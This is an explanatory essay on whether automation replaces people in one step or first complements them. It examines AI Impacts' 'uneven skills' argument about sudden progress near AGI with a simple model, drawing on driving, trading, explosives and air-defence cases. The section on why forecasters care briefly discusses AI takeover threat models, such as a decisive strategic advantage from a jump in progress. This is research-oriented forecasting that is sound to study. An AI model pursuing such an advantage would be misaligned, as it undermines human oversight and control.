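# Does automation replace people in one step, or can computers help them first?

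## What is the argument, and what does it answer?

Automation can move work from people to machines in two ways. In *replacement*, a machine does a whole task without a person, as a driverless taxi does. In *complementing*, a machine does part of the task while a person does or directs the rest, as when a driver uses a navigation app.

People who forecast the course of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what happens when computers go from helping people with a task to replacing them. Some argue that a machine able to take over a whole human task must already be far better than people at parts of it, so performance on those parts will jump when it takes over. Others reply that people will have been using the machine's strengths for years by then, so there will be little or no jump. This is part of a wider disagreement about whether the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI),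 meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, will continue a steady trend or break from it.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, covers both positions in a few paragraphs of its survey *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, published on 23 February 2018 and last updated on 26 May 2020. The group went through eleven arguments for expecting a sudden jump near AGI and found none convincing, but called the matter an open question. Katja Grace, who started the collection, explained her reasons a day later in *Will AI see sudden progress?* (Grace, 2018). She complained that the debate had changed few minds and that much of the evidence was in private conversations. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had much the same idea at the same time and wrote his own account of the reasons to expect a slow or a fast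 takeoff, the period in which AI goes from doing some human work to doing all of it and more.

### What counts as a jump

AI Impacts defines a discontinuity as a single technological advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above its past trend. It measures the size of the jump by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate. If a measure had been rising by 40 points a year and a new product raised it by 200, the jump would be five years. Using years lets AI Impacts compare jumps in chess ratings with jumps in aeroplane speed, but it still has to decide how to extend the old trend, which it admits it does by judgement.

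Its example comes from computer chess. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates programs by playing them against one another over thousands of games, and the best program's rating rose quite regularly for decades. AI Impacts estimated that in 2007 the rating jumped by a little over five years' worth of progress. When it measured the same series again for *Historic trends in chess AI* (2020), it dated the jump to 2008 and put it at four years. The association had moved some programs to much faster test computers just as a new program, Deep Rybka 3, overtook its older version, and AI Impacts concluded that the hardware and the software had both contributed. Part of the jump therefore came from a change in test equipment, which is a reason to be careful with any single curve.

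Four or five years is also a small jump by the standards of AI Impacts, which is interested in jumps of about ten years or more and regards them as rare in the history of technology. The group excludes measures that start from zero, because even a trivial change then counts as an infinite number of years' progress. The first scooter of a new brand, for example, takes the number of such scooters from zero to one. Very fast growth does not count as a jump either. If AI systems improve AI research, and each improvement speeds up the next, progress may become extremely fast without any sudden jump. AI Impacts grants that people living through such growth might not notice the difference between it and a jump.

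### Why forecasters care

Grace began by asking whether advanced AI could let a small group of people, or of AI systems, take over the world. This is easier to imagine if there is a jump in AI progress. While progress is smooth, the leading developer's rivals have systems nearly as good as its own, so its lead gives it only the advantage of a few months' progress. If a single advance puts a developer ten years ahead, its rivals need ten years to catch up at the old pace. AI Impacts names this danger, a "decisive strategic advantage" for one party, along with the possibility that a single deployment matters more than everything before it.

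The other concern is time to react. If progress is gradual, weaker systems come first and make their mistakes while the stakes are lower, so engineers and governments can learn from them. A sudden jump removes some of those chances to learn. Gradual progress could still lead to trouble, and Grace herself thought a takeover was possible, though less likely, without a step change in anything.

Not everyone who expects enormous change expects it in one step. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what may follow human-level AI (AGI), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) suggest that a series of transformations may be a better picture than a single one when AGI arrives. They think progress might continue to accelerate after AGI, which would make its arrival one large change among several. This reasoning does not depend on people using a machine's abilities.

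### The uneven skills argument

AI Impacts calls one of its eleven arguments "uneven skills", and it needs no theory of intelligence. Any task draws on many separate abilities, or axes. A driver has to find the way, hold a lane, judge the speed of other cars and notice cyclists. To replace the driver, a machine must reach some minimum on every one of these, because a car that does everything else superbly but can't notice cyclists can't drive alone. But there is no reason to expect a machine's abilities to reach their minimums at the same time. Replacement has to wait for the slowest one, and the others keep improving while engineers work on it. By the time the last ability reaches its minimum, some of the others will be far above human level.

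AI Impacts illustrates this with bicycles. By the time a self-driving car is safe enough to drive without a person in all circumstances, it might be much better than people at noticing bicycles. Until then, people do the noticing, so bicycle safety might jump when such cars become common. The car's detection of bicycles may have improved only a little each year in the laboratory, but safety on the road would move at once from the level of human drivers to the level the machine had reached some time before.

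In the argument, the jump comes only when such cars "become common". Each car may switch overnight from human to machine noticing, but if the cars take twenty years to spread, a country's accident figures will change gradually. For a jump to appear in a national statistic, adoption has to be quick as well as complete.

The same argument applies to AGI. The first system able to do a wide variety of tasks as well as a person will be much better than a person on some axes, and there may be a discontinuity on those axes. A drawing that AI Impacts reproduces shows the first "human-level" system as substantially superhuman on *most* axes. The argument alone doesn't establish whether it would be some or most, because that depends on how far apart the abilities are when the slowest one reaches human level.

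In 2026, AI's strongest and weakest skills are far apart. Genewein and colleagues list two feats by AI systems. They put forward a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a problem about quantum speed-ups, written in the proof-checking language Lean, and they moved a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Yet current models still miscount objects in pictures. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark, consists of questions that people typically solve in about a minute. The five best of the 18 models in its main comparison got 96% to 98% of them right on a single try. When the testers required four correct answers in a row on each of four versions of a question, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded on 92.4% of the sets and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on 73.7%. About three quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading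 images. People and models also found different kinds of question hard. Across 19 kinds, human and model accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.64, and people did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The testers chose questions that had defeated earlier models, so the scores are a poor guide to everyday reliability, and only the order of difficulty is comparable between people and machines. The uneven skills argument relies on that order. Weak spots are harder to identify in longer work. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) had Fable 5.2 rebuild a famously hard literature course as a website. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the model did not detect the problem.

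The unevenness may last, for several reasons that Toner gave in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk from October 2025. Developers can train a model intensively in mathematics and code, where they can check its answers automatically, but much less easily in business strategy. Some jobs come with their whole context in text, while others depend on knowing which colleague to ring about an out-of-date form. Some settings contain opponents who want the system to fail, and some work is physical. Toner accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at most or all things. But she is doubtful about the "drop-in remote worker", an AI system that does everything a human remote worker does and can directly replace one. She argues that such a system might come only after everything around it has already changed. The uneven skills argument depends on something very like that worker, and AI Impacts attacks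 this assumption.

### The reply

The first of AI Impacts' two objections is statistical. Nothing in the argument is specific to AI, so the same jump should appear whenever one kind of process replaces another. Such replacements are common, so if large jumps are rare, uneven skills cannot be producing many of them. This objection is only as reliable as the historical record, and it would not explain why the jumps fail to appear.

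The other objection is that the argument assumes a machine must replace a person in one step. AI Impacts thinks this is usually false, because new technology can usually complement people first. Drivers already let a computer find the route, so the arrival of self-driving cars will not cause a discontinuity in how well cars on the road navigate. Where people use a machine this way, performance rises as the machine improves, and replacing the person then adds little.

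The group concedes that a computer complementing a person is less efficient than a more integrated system. A driver may mishear an instruction or miss a turning, so the trip falls short of the route the computer planned. Replacing the driver would therefore still bring some gain, even on an axis like navigation. Help from the computer beforehand makes that jump smaller, by an amount that depends on how much of the machine's ability the person can use.

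On some axes, a computer's advantage cannot be passed on to a human. AI Impacts points out that if a computer works very fast but cannot drive safely, nobody can combine its speed with a human's steering. A computer can help with routes because it can prepare the advice before the driver reaches the junction. It cannot help with reaction speed in the same way, because reaction time includes every step from seeing to steering, and a process that includes a person takes at least as long as the person does. The argument's own example of bicycles, to which AI Impacts does not return, falls between the two. A machine could warn a driver of a cyclist the driver had missed, but the driver would still need time to brake.

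A slow human matters less in other kinds of work. *The Shape of AI*, an earlier essay from Mollick's newsletter One Useful Thing, describes a project in which researchers used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update twelve Cochrane reviews, which are large studies that pool the evidence on a medical question. The job took two days instead of roughly twelve work-years. It still needed an expert, because the system could not open supplementary files or write to authors for unpublished data. But the process kept most of the machine's speed because the expert only had to handle these exceptions. So the limit that AI Impacts found comes as much from driving's need for human input at every moment as from the human's speed.

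Mollick's essay also gives the other side some support. He expects AI to improve suddenly each time a laboratory fixes a "reverse salient", the historian Thomas Hughes's term for the one lagging part that holds back a whole system. For example, models could already research and summarise a subject well, but their slides stayed dull until they could generate good images, and then the whole product improved at once. This is the uneven skills argument on a small scale, except that in Mollick's account each jump has so far left new areas where people are needed.

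AI Impacts concludes that the argument "seems successfully countered", and says two things would change its mind. The first is finding that it had overlooked a trend of such jumps in other technologies, perhaps because they resemble the uninteresting zero-to-one cases or occur in things that are hard to measure. The second is finding further reasons to expect the effect from AGI in particular, especially if technologies that complement people do not reduce it much.

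The second condition is more likely to hold than the verdict suggests. Speed is one of the clearest advantages computers have over people, and AI Impacts says a human driver cannot borrow a computer's speed. The explanation that computers complement people therefore fails for speed, and only the statistical objection remains as a reason to doubt a jump to full replacement.

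## How big is the jump, with and without earlier machine help?

A small model illustrates how much difference earlier help makes. Its scores are round numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, not measurements of real drivers.

Take one axis of a task, axis *i*. An unaided person scores *h* on it and the machine scores *m*, on a scale where 2 means twice as good as 1. The machine may work alone only once it meets the minimum standard on every axis, so the takeover date is the day its slowest ability gets there. If nobody has used the machine before then, performance on the axis goes from *h* to *m* on that day:

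jump without earlier help = *m* / *h*

Now suppose that people have been using the machine as an aid. Some of its ability is lost on the way, so only a share λ (the Greek letter lambda, a number from 0 to 1) reaches the result. The aided person scores λ*m*, or *h* if that is higher, since a driver can switch off a useless aid. The larger of the two is written max(*h*, λ*m*), so:

jump with earlier help = *m* / max(*h*, λ*m*)

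The table applies this to a car on the takeover date. People score 1 on every axis, and the machine's judgement has just reached 1, which allows it to drive alone. For speed, λ is zero because the driver still has to react.

| Axis | Machine (*m*) | Share carried over (λ) | Aided driver | Jump without earlier help | Jump with earlier help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 10 | 0.9 | 9 | 10 times | 1.11 times |
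| Noticing cyclists | 5 | 0.6 | 3 | 5 times | 1.67 times |
| Speed | 20 | 0 | 1 | 20 times | 20 times |
| Judgement | 1 | any | 1 | none | none |

Earlier machine help nearly removes the jump in navigation but does not reduce the jump in speed. Once an aided person does better than an unaided one, *m* cancels from the top and bottom of the formula's fraction, so the jump is 1/λ however far the machine is ahead of people.

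The uneven skills argument depends on a long wait for the slowest ability. If the machine improves by 10% a year in navigation and speed, it needs about 24 years to go from human level in navigation to ten times that level. If poor judgement delayed the takeover by another ten years, its navigation would reach 26 times human level, and people who had never used it would see a jump of that size. Drivers who had followed its directions all along would still see a jump of 1.11 times. The same delay would raise the jump in speed from 20 times to 52 times. A regulator who demanded better-than-human judgement would cause the same kind of delay.

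The model simplifies teamwork by assuming that people always follow their own judgment or the machine's, whichever is better, and that the pair never beats the machine. Real teams don't always choose so well. The model also treats weak aids as worthless. With λ at 0.6, a cyclist detector has to be two-thirds better than a driver before it helps the driver at all. But a mediocre detector will sometimes catch a cyclist the driver missed, so detectors probably start to help earlier than the formula implies.

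### From ratios to years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* converts a jump into years of earlier progress, then subtracts the years that actually passed since the previous record. It classifies a jump of at least ten years as substantial and one of at least a hundred years as large.

If progress compounds at a yearly rate *g*, the years of progress needed to equal a jump are the logarithm of the jump divided by the logarithm of 1 + *g*. While λ stays the same, an aided driver improves as fast as the machine does. At 10% a year, the jump in navigation then equals 1.1 years of progress and the jump in noticing cyclists equals 5.4 years, both below the ten-year mark.

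The jump in reaction speed can't be expressed in years of previous progress, because drivers' reactions were not improving. AI Impacts accepts that its measure is unhelpful in such cases. If reactions had been improving by 1% a year for some other reason, the jump of 20 times would equal about 300 years of progress. If navigation had improved at the same rate without earlier machine help, its jump of 10 times would equal about 230 years. Earlier help therefore lowers the number of years both by making the jump smaller and by making the previous trend steeper.

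### The best system and the average in use

The figures so far are for a single driver with the best aid available, but the national average depends on how many drivers use one. If only 40% of drivers use navigation aids, the average score before takeover is 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 1 = 4.2. Replacing every driver at once would then raise the average to 10, which is 2.4 times as high. For drivers with the best aid, the score would rise only from 9 to 10, or 1.11 times as high.

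The 40% figure is invented, and it is too low for navigation. *Drivers ditch road signs for sat navs as young motorists struggle* (Visavadia, 2026) reports a British survey in which 90% of motorists used satellite navigation or an app for most trips. With that share, the average before takeover would be 8.2, and the jump would be a factor of 1.22.

If driverless cars spread slowly, the national figures would rise gradually. Suppose, in the model, that nobody has had help with noticing cyclists and that machines replace 5% of drivers each year. The best system available goes from 1 to 5 on the first day, but the average rises only from 1 to 1.2 over the first year, and it keeps rising by 0.2 a year for two decades.

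Car safety equipment has spread at about this pace. A new feature typically takes decades to reach most vehicles on the road, according to *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024) from the Highway Loss Data Institute, a US body that studies insurance claims. Some systems that prevent collisions reduced claims considerably, but they had a limited effect on crashes overall because manufacturers first fitted them to a small number of luxury cars.

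Slow adoption of the aid can therefore make the jump larger, because replacement has more left to add, while slow replacement can conceal the jump by spreading the gain over time. For example, if 40% of drivers use navigation aids and 5% of all drivers are replaced in a year, average navigation rises from 4.2 to about 4.5. AI Impacts allows for this gap between capability and use in its list of possible measures of the cotton gin, a machine that takes the seeds out of cotton. The list separates the amount a gin could process per minute in perfect laboratory conditions from the amount users actually process in a day.

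### How the choice of measure creates or hides a jump

Even when adoption is slow, a jump can show up in the average. If machines that react 20 times as fast as people replace 5% of drivers in a year, average reaction speed rises by 95%, from 1 to 1.95. But average reaction time falls by less than 5%, from 1 to about 0.95, because only 5% of drivers were replaced and each machine still takes a twentieth of the human time. For safety, reaction time is the better measure, because the distance a car travels before the brakes come on is proportional to it.

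Explosives are a historical case. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that their power relative to the same weight of TNT rose from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years, and that the first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts this jump at around seven thousand years of progress. But Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, had already questioned measuring energy by weight, since a buyer might care more about price. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. The same explosive power from one more atomic bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800, or $111,000 if the cost of the whole programme is divided among the bombs built so far. Measured by price, there was no clear progress. AI Impacts calls the evidence weak, partly because the older prices cover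 only the explosive and not the rest of the bomb.

Even a simple measure, such as the speed of a message, can depend on the message's length. Before 1858 the fastest ships took more than a week to carry a message across the Atlantic. The first transatlantic telegraph cable sent 98 words in 16 hours, which was a large jump for short messages, but Grace calculates that a ship would still have been faster for anything above about 1,400 words. A measure can also miss an improvement. Penicillin seems to have been little more effective against syphilis than the drug before it, so counting only cures per completed treatment would show almost no progress, even though penicillin was much less unpleasant to take.

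AI Impacts expects narrow measures to jump more than broad ones. For example, it expects miles per dollar to jump more for one brand of scooter than for scooters in general, and more for scooters than for all transport. Transatlantic travel was an exception, because aeroplane speed, the narrow measure, rose fairly smoothly while the speed of the fastest crossing by any means, the broad one, jumped. Aeroplanes got steadily faster after 1903, but they couldn't cross the ocean until their range reached about 1,600 miles. When Alcock and Brown made the first non-stop flight in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the record passenger liner.

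This is how the model works, with range as the slowest axis. Nobody could use an aeroplane's speed to make a ship faster, so λ was zero. Grace found the same pattern with the first intercontinental missile, which in 1957 cut the time for delivering a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. She thinks someone watching rocket speeds could plausibly have predicted that jump.

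Across the trends Grace reviewed, jumps of ten years or more were much more common in features of individual products, such as the size of ships or the firing rate of guns. Trends in these features averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for other measures. The three measures closest to overall value had none. That is a very small sample, and Grace warns that value was hard to measure, so her team may have missed some jumps. The team had also looked for trends that people suspected of jumping. Still, the difference suggests that a jump in one technical feature is poor evidence of a jump in the value of the whole task.

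The size of the jump also depends on how the axes combine. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) assume that the qualities of a worker's tasks multiply, so doing one badly reduces the value of the rest. If the four driving scores multiply, the aided driver's total is 9 × 3 × 1 × 1 = 27 and the machine's is 10 × 5 × 20 × 1 = 1,000, a jump of about 37 times. If a journey is only as good as its weakest axis, both score 1 and there is no jump. Replacing the driver would then save the driver's wages without improving the journey for the passenger.

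### Payoff thresholds

Smooth technical progress might still bring a sudden gain in value. AI Impacts calls this the argument from payoff thresholds and gives the example of boats, which may improve gradually until one can reach the next island. The rule that a machine must meet every standard before it drives alone creates such a threshold. A small improvement in judgement, from 0.99 to 1, lets a machine that could only assist a driver drive alone.

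Against this, AI Impacts argues that value should rise more smoothly than technical performance. In its example, guns become a hundred times more useful once their bullets go faster than 500 metres a second. Makers whose guns reach 100 metres a second would be willing to spend nearly a hundred times as much to reach 500. If they succeed, bullet speed jumps, but buyers pay far more for the better gun, so value for money does not jump much. The group calls this argument theoretical and says it does not know how well supported it is, though it thinks nuclear weapons fit the pattern.

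If the reasoning holds for driving, the reward for replacing drivers should attract investment in machine judgement, the ability that is delaying automation. Machines would then take over sooner, and their other abilities would have less time to get ahead of their judgement. Early driverless cars might also cost so much that their owners would save little by not needing a driver. Both effects depend on developers foreseeing the threshold for replacing drivers and being able to reach it faster by spending more.

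Firms may also decide that full automation is not worth the price. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) treat automation as a matter of degree and ask how accurate a system a firm should pay for. Each gain in accuracy costs more than the last, so going from good to nearly perfect can cost many times what it took to become good. A firm stops when the next improvement would cost more than the labour it saves, and people do the rest. Across 420 tasks that involve computer vision, about 11% of the pay for such work was worth automating for individual firms, and most of the saving came from partial automation. If firms stop there for good, machines never take over the whole task, so there is no jump. But when many firms share one system, each pays less of the fixed cost, and Li and colleagues find that the best choice moves towards automating most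 of the task.

Other economists do expect abrupt changes in who does the work. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) study jobs made up of steps in a fixed order. A firm can have a person check the AI's output after every step, or let the AI run several steps in a chain and have the person check only the final result. As the AI gets better, the cheapest arrangement can switch suddenly from one to the other.

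The amount of work AI does unsupervised can jump even when the time a worker spends checking it barely changes. In a made-up example, a job has three steps, the AI gets each one right with probability *p*, and a check takes ten minutes. If a worker checks every step and has the AI repeat any failures, the expected checking time is 30/*p* minutes. If the worker checks only the end, any mistake means the AI must redo the whole job, so the expected time is 10/*p*³ minutes. The two are equal, at 52 minutes, when *p* is about 0.58. Once *p* rises past that point, the firm switches to checking only the end. Two of the three steps then go ahead without a human check, but the worker's time hardly changes because the firm switches where both arrangements take the same time.

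Demirer and colleagues looked for chaining in data on how people use AI and found that steps done by AI were next to one another far more often than chance would produce. That fits the theory, though it does not show a sudden switch over time. Gans and Goldfarb reach a similar result with a different model, in which a worker divides a fixed amount of time among tasks. Automating one task leaves more time for the others, which changes whether those are worth automating. Firms may then have to automate several tasks together or none, even if the machines improve smoothly.

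AI Impacts doubts that a machine's value leaps when it goes from slightly worse than a person to slightly better. Its reasoning is that people differ in skill and a machine's advantage varies from task to task, so machines overtake people gradually. But it allows for an exception where someone has to hire either the person or the machine. Driving comes close to this, since a car either needs somebody at the wheel or does not.

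### What the reply needs on each axis

Earlier help can prevent a jump on an axis only if people can borrow the ability. In the model, λ must be greater than *h*/*m*. If λ is zero, no improvement in the machine can meet that condition.

People also have to start using the machine's help early. Suppose a manufacturer doesn't sell its cyclist detector until it scores 5. A driver who buys one goes from 1 to 3 overnight, so much of the jump still happens, only on the day the detector goes on sale instead of the takeover date. If the manufacturer sells the detector once it scores 1.67 and keeps updating it, the same driver reaches 3 gradually.

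The size of the jump depends on both how many people use the aid and how much of the machine's ability it gives them. Suppose a share *a* of people use the aid, it passes on a share λ of the machine's ability, and the machine is far better than any person. Replacing everyone at once then multiplies the average by about 1/(*a*λ). With λ at 0.9, that factor is 2.8 if 40% of people use the aid and 1.2 if 90% do. If everyone uses the aid but λ is only 0.3, the factor is still 3.3.

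## Which machine abilities can be lent to a person?

The values of λ in the driving example were assumptions. In real work, λ depends mainly on whether a person has time to use the machine's output and how often the work needs a fresh judgement from them.

Engineers have studied how to divide work between people and machines since the middle of the last century. In a 1951 report on air traffic control, the American psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues listed what each did better. They thought people were better at noticing faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long ago and exercising judgement, while machines were better at responding quickly, repeating routine work, calculating and doing several things at once. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (2014) examines why the list has lasted.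 Computers now clearly surpass people in at least one ability the list credited to people, long-term memory. In *Reflections on the 1951 Fitts list*, Winter and Hancock (2015) asked whether people now believe that machines surpass them.

In the model's terms, Fitts compared *h* with *m* on each axis, but that comparison doesn't determine λ. He listed both calculation and quick responses as machine strengths, yet a person can use a machine's calculations but usually not its quick responses.

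### Work the machine can finish first

The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider came closer to the question of λ in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). He expected much the same order of events as AI Impacts does. He thought machines would probably outdo the human brain at most things eventually, but first there would be "a fairly long interim" in which people and computers made the main intellectual advances together. He suggested this partnership might take five years to develop and last 15, then added that the 15 might be 10 or 500.

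His evidence was a record of his own working hours in 1957. He had spent about 85% of what he regarded as thinking time preparing to think, by finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. For example, he had to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise. The experimenters had all measured the noise differently, so he spent several hours converting their figures into a common form. He then needed only a few seconds to see the answer.

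A computer can do those hours of conversion before the person looks at anything, and the finished graph will still be correct when they read it. The same is true of a fact retrieved from memory or a document found by a search. The person's slowness hardly matters here, because they start after the machine has finished and no deadline falls in between. λ is therefore close to 1 for the calculation itself, although the other 15% of Licklider's time would still limit how much sooner he finished. He also admitted that he had often chosen what to work on by how much clerical labour it involved, so a fast calculator can also let someone take up questions they would otherwise have avoided.

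In 1960, a computer's ability to calculate was harder to lend to a person. Licklider imagined a commander directing a battle with a computer of the time. The commander formulates the problem today and spends tomorrow with a programmer. Next week the computer takes five minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to calculate, then prints a sheet 20 feet long that only suggests a tactic to investigate further. The battle is over long before that. Nearly all the delay came from getting the problem into the machine and the answer out, and engineers have since removed most of it with better programming languages, screens and shared computers. These improvements raised λ for calculation without making people quicker, so they cannot remove a delay that comes from a person's own reaction time.

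Licklider expected computers to help people before replacing them, but he also described systems where the attempt to replace people came first. Designers of some large control systems tried to automate everything, fell short, and left human operators the functions they could not feasibly automate. The operators were there more to help the machine than to get help from it.

### From advice to automatic action

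A machine can help at several points in a task. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It divides a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, each of which can be automated to a different degree. Its scale for choosing an action has ten levels. At level 4 the computer suggests one option, and at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to object before it acts. At level 7 it acts first and then reports, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

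*Information before a decision* leaves the person in charge of the pace. A driver needs a few seconds to hear a navigation instruction, decide whether to follow it and turn the wheel, and the instruction can come half a minute before the junction. Licklider thought a company president had even less need for speed, since business usually moved slowly enough for briefings and conferences. But a military commander might have only ten minutes for a critical decision, so Licklider expected commanders to need computers they could talk to.

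*A warning* arrives when the event is already under way. The person has to notice the alarm, find out what it refers to, choose a response and carry it out. Suppose a cyclist detector sounds *L* seconds before a collision and the driver needs *r* seconds to look, understand and brake. A machine that braked by itself would have almost all of the *L* seconds in which to slow the car. The driver has *L* − *r*. Measured by the time left for braking, the share carried over is:

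λ = 1 − *r* / *L*, or zero if *r* is larger than *L*

If the alarm comes five seconds ahead and the driver needs two to respond, λ is 0.6, the value assumed earlier for noticing cyclists. With ten seconds' notice it rises to 0.8, and with two seconds' notice it falls to zero. A faster processor in the detector would save only milliseconds. A sensor with a longer range would help much more, because a machine's speed is useful to a person only when it gives them earlier notice. False alarms can lower λ, since a driver who has heard many may take longer to respond to a real one.

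The same subtraction applies to the time allowed for objections at level 6. If the computer allows two seconds for an objection and the person needs five to understand what it is about to do, the system is in practice at level 7.

Automating *a narrow action* removes the person from the urgent moment. In automatic emergency braking, the car brakes for an obstacle without the driver having to notice it or decide anything first, and the driver does everything else. The driver may then need several seconds to notice what the car did and carry on, but by then the dangerous part is over. Braking can give drivers some of a computer's speed years before any car drives alone, because stopping is usually the right response to an imminent collision and takes little judgement. AI Impacts' claim that nobody can lend a computer's speed to a human driver is right about steering through traffic, where a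 person has to keep choosing what to do, but it doesn't fully hold for braking.

*Full execution under rules* extends the same idea to a whole activity. People decide in advance what the machine may do, how much, and when it must stop. They may spend weeks on this. While it runs, they watch and can switch it off, but it does not wait for them.

### Judging once for many actions

The last two forms of help avoid the limit on speed by separating the judgement from the action. If a trader takes two seconds to approve each trade, a program that could make a thousand trades a second makes one every two seconds, and a faster program would hardly make more. If each two-second judgement covers 18,000 trades, the program spends 18 seconds trading for every two it spends waiting, so it works at 90% of its full speed.

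However, the person's judgement gets older as the machine acts on it. The last of the 18,000 trades depends on an opinion somebody formed 18 seconds earlier, and the market may have changed since. A rule written last month relies on even older judgement. People can therefore have more of the machine's speed if they accept less up-to-date judgement, and how worthwhile this is depends on how quickly the situation changes.

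*Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) cites figures showing that trading programs handled 92% of the volume of shares traded in the United States in 2019. People decide in advance what the programs should do, but they seldom approve individual trades. The Chicago Fed (2010), a regional branch of the US central bank, warned that high-frequency trading could produce errors and losses far faster than trading on a floor or through a screen. It described automatic controls that check for risks before and after each trade, using rules that people also set in advance.

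### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell almost 1,000 points during the day, a record at the time, and rapidly recovered. The fall followed a large sale of E-Minis, which are futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reported the regulators' finding that a fund manager had set a program to sell them at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

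The rule treated heavy trading as a sign that there were plenty of willing buyers, which is reasonable on most days. But regulators concluded that high volume does not make a market liquid (one where people can sell without moving the price much). The program sold in proportion to trading volume, so when alarm made others trade more, it sold faster.

According to the timeline in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2.32 and 2.45 in the afternoon and kept selling until 2.51, by which time prices were rising again. Somebody could have switched it off at any point in those 19 minutes, so human reaction time does not explain why the sale continued. Having time to intervene only helps if a person is watching, recognises that the rule no longer fits and is willing to overrule it.

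The worst moment was too fast for anyone to react to. Testifying to the US Senate for CME Group, which runs the exchange where E-Minis trade, Duffy (2010) described a fall of 12.75 points in about half a second. A safeguard then automatically paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price rose by more than 40 points in three minutes. CME Group (2010) credited the pause with giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. The company had an interest in praising its own safeguard, but FOW's timeline also shows selling pressure easing after the pause.

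The safeguard detected the fall and stopped trading, which people are too slow to do. The pause then gave them some time, making *L* longer in the formula for warnings. Five seconds is enough for other programs and for traders who are ready to act, but hardly enough for anyone to find out why a price has collapsed. The pause also covered only the futures, while a second crisis was developing in individual shares, some of which lost almost all their value. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) explained that regulators later required exchanges to stop trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes. A pause of that length gives people time to read the news and telephone one another.

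Exchanges also cancelled some of the day's trades afterwards. That is another way to use slow human judgement in a fast system, but it works only when someone can reverse the result.

### Events shorter than a human reaction

Many smaller price movements end before a person could respond, even to a perfect warning. Johnson and colleagues counted 18,520 of them in a 2013 article, *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*. Such a movement is usually defined as a price change of at least 0.8% in one direction, over about ten or more trades, within 1.5 seconds. Johnson's team thought trading at this speed had entered an "all-machine phase", in which fast programs produced the movements by placing many small orders.

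Other researchers dispute the cause. *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2017) examined 5,529 such events from 2007 and 2008. In nearly 60% of them, a single order had moved the price by at least 0.5%, and a person could have placed that order. The data recorded times only to the second, which is coarse for events this short. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) had already blamed market regulations and the division of trading among many exchanges.

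Using much finer timings, Henrichs and colleagues found 526 events among 100 heavily traded shares in 2014 and 1,461 among a similar group in 2021. A third of the 2021 events happened on one day in January, during a rush to buy shares that other investors had bet against. Even without that day, 2021 had nearly twice as many events as 2014. The researchers attribute most of the events to brief shortages of orders, which both people and programs can cause, and conclude that the mix of traders makes little difference.

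This disagreement is about who starts the events, and it matters less to the question of who can stop them. Even if a person placed the order that set one off, another person could not intervene before it ended, and Henrichs and colleagues accept that such short times severely limit what human staff can do. Supervision during the event therefore has a λ of zero, and only rules already in place can help. The market often recovers on its own. In the sample that Braun and colleagues studied, about a quarter of the prices had almost recovered after one more trade, though about 30% had regained less than a fifth of the movement even after dozens of trades.

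### Situations nobody foresaw

Rules set in advance can cover only the situations their authors thought of. Licklider considered handling very unlikely situations one of the human operator's most important functions, because there are so many of them that their combined probability is often too large to neglect. Suppose a system's designers leave out a thousand unrelated kinds of event, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening on a given day. The chance that at least one happens that day is about 9.5%, so something unforeseen will happen roughly every eleven days.

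When the computers Licklider knew reached a case their program didn't cover, they stopped and waited for someone to extend it. The program that sold the E-Minis kept going because nothing in its instructions marked that afternoon as unusual. Designers can try to build in a stop for unusual conditions, as the exchange did, but they have to decide beforehand what counts as unusual.

In air defence, stopping may be as dangerous as carrying on. The American Patriot system has an automatic mode that can fire at incoming targets without an operator approving each launch, because a crew facing many missiles at once might not have time to consider each one. Crews can also keep the decision to fire for themselves. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado aircraft returning to its base, killing both men aboard. The system had classified the aircraft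 as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found the criteria for that classification too broad, because they allowed for the many anti-radiation missiles in use around the world. Narrower criteria based on the weapons Iraq was known to have would have been safer.

The crew made the final decision in this case, but they had only about a minute. That was not enough time to establish independently what the object was, especially without their full communications equipment and with training that had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. This was formally level 5, in which a person approves the action, but most of the judgement had come from whoever wrote the criteria. The crew's approval delayed the action and did little to check it.

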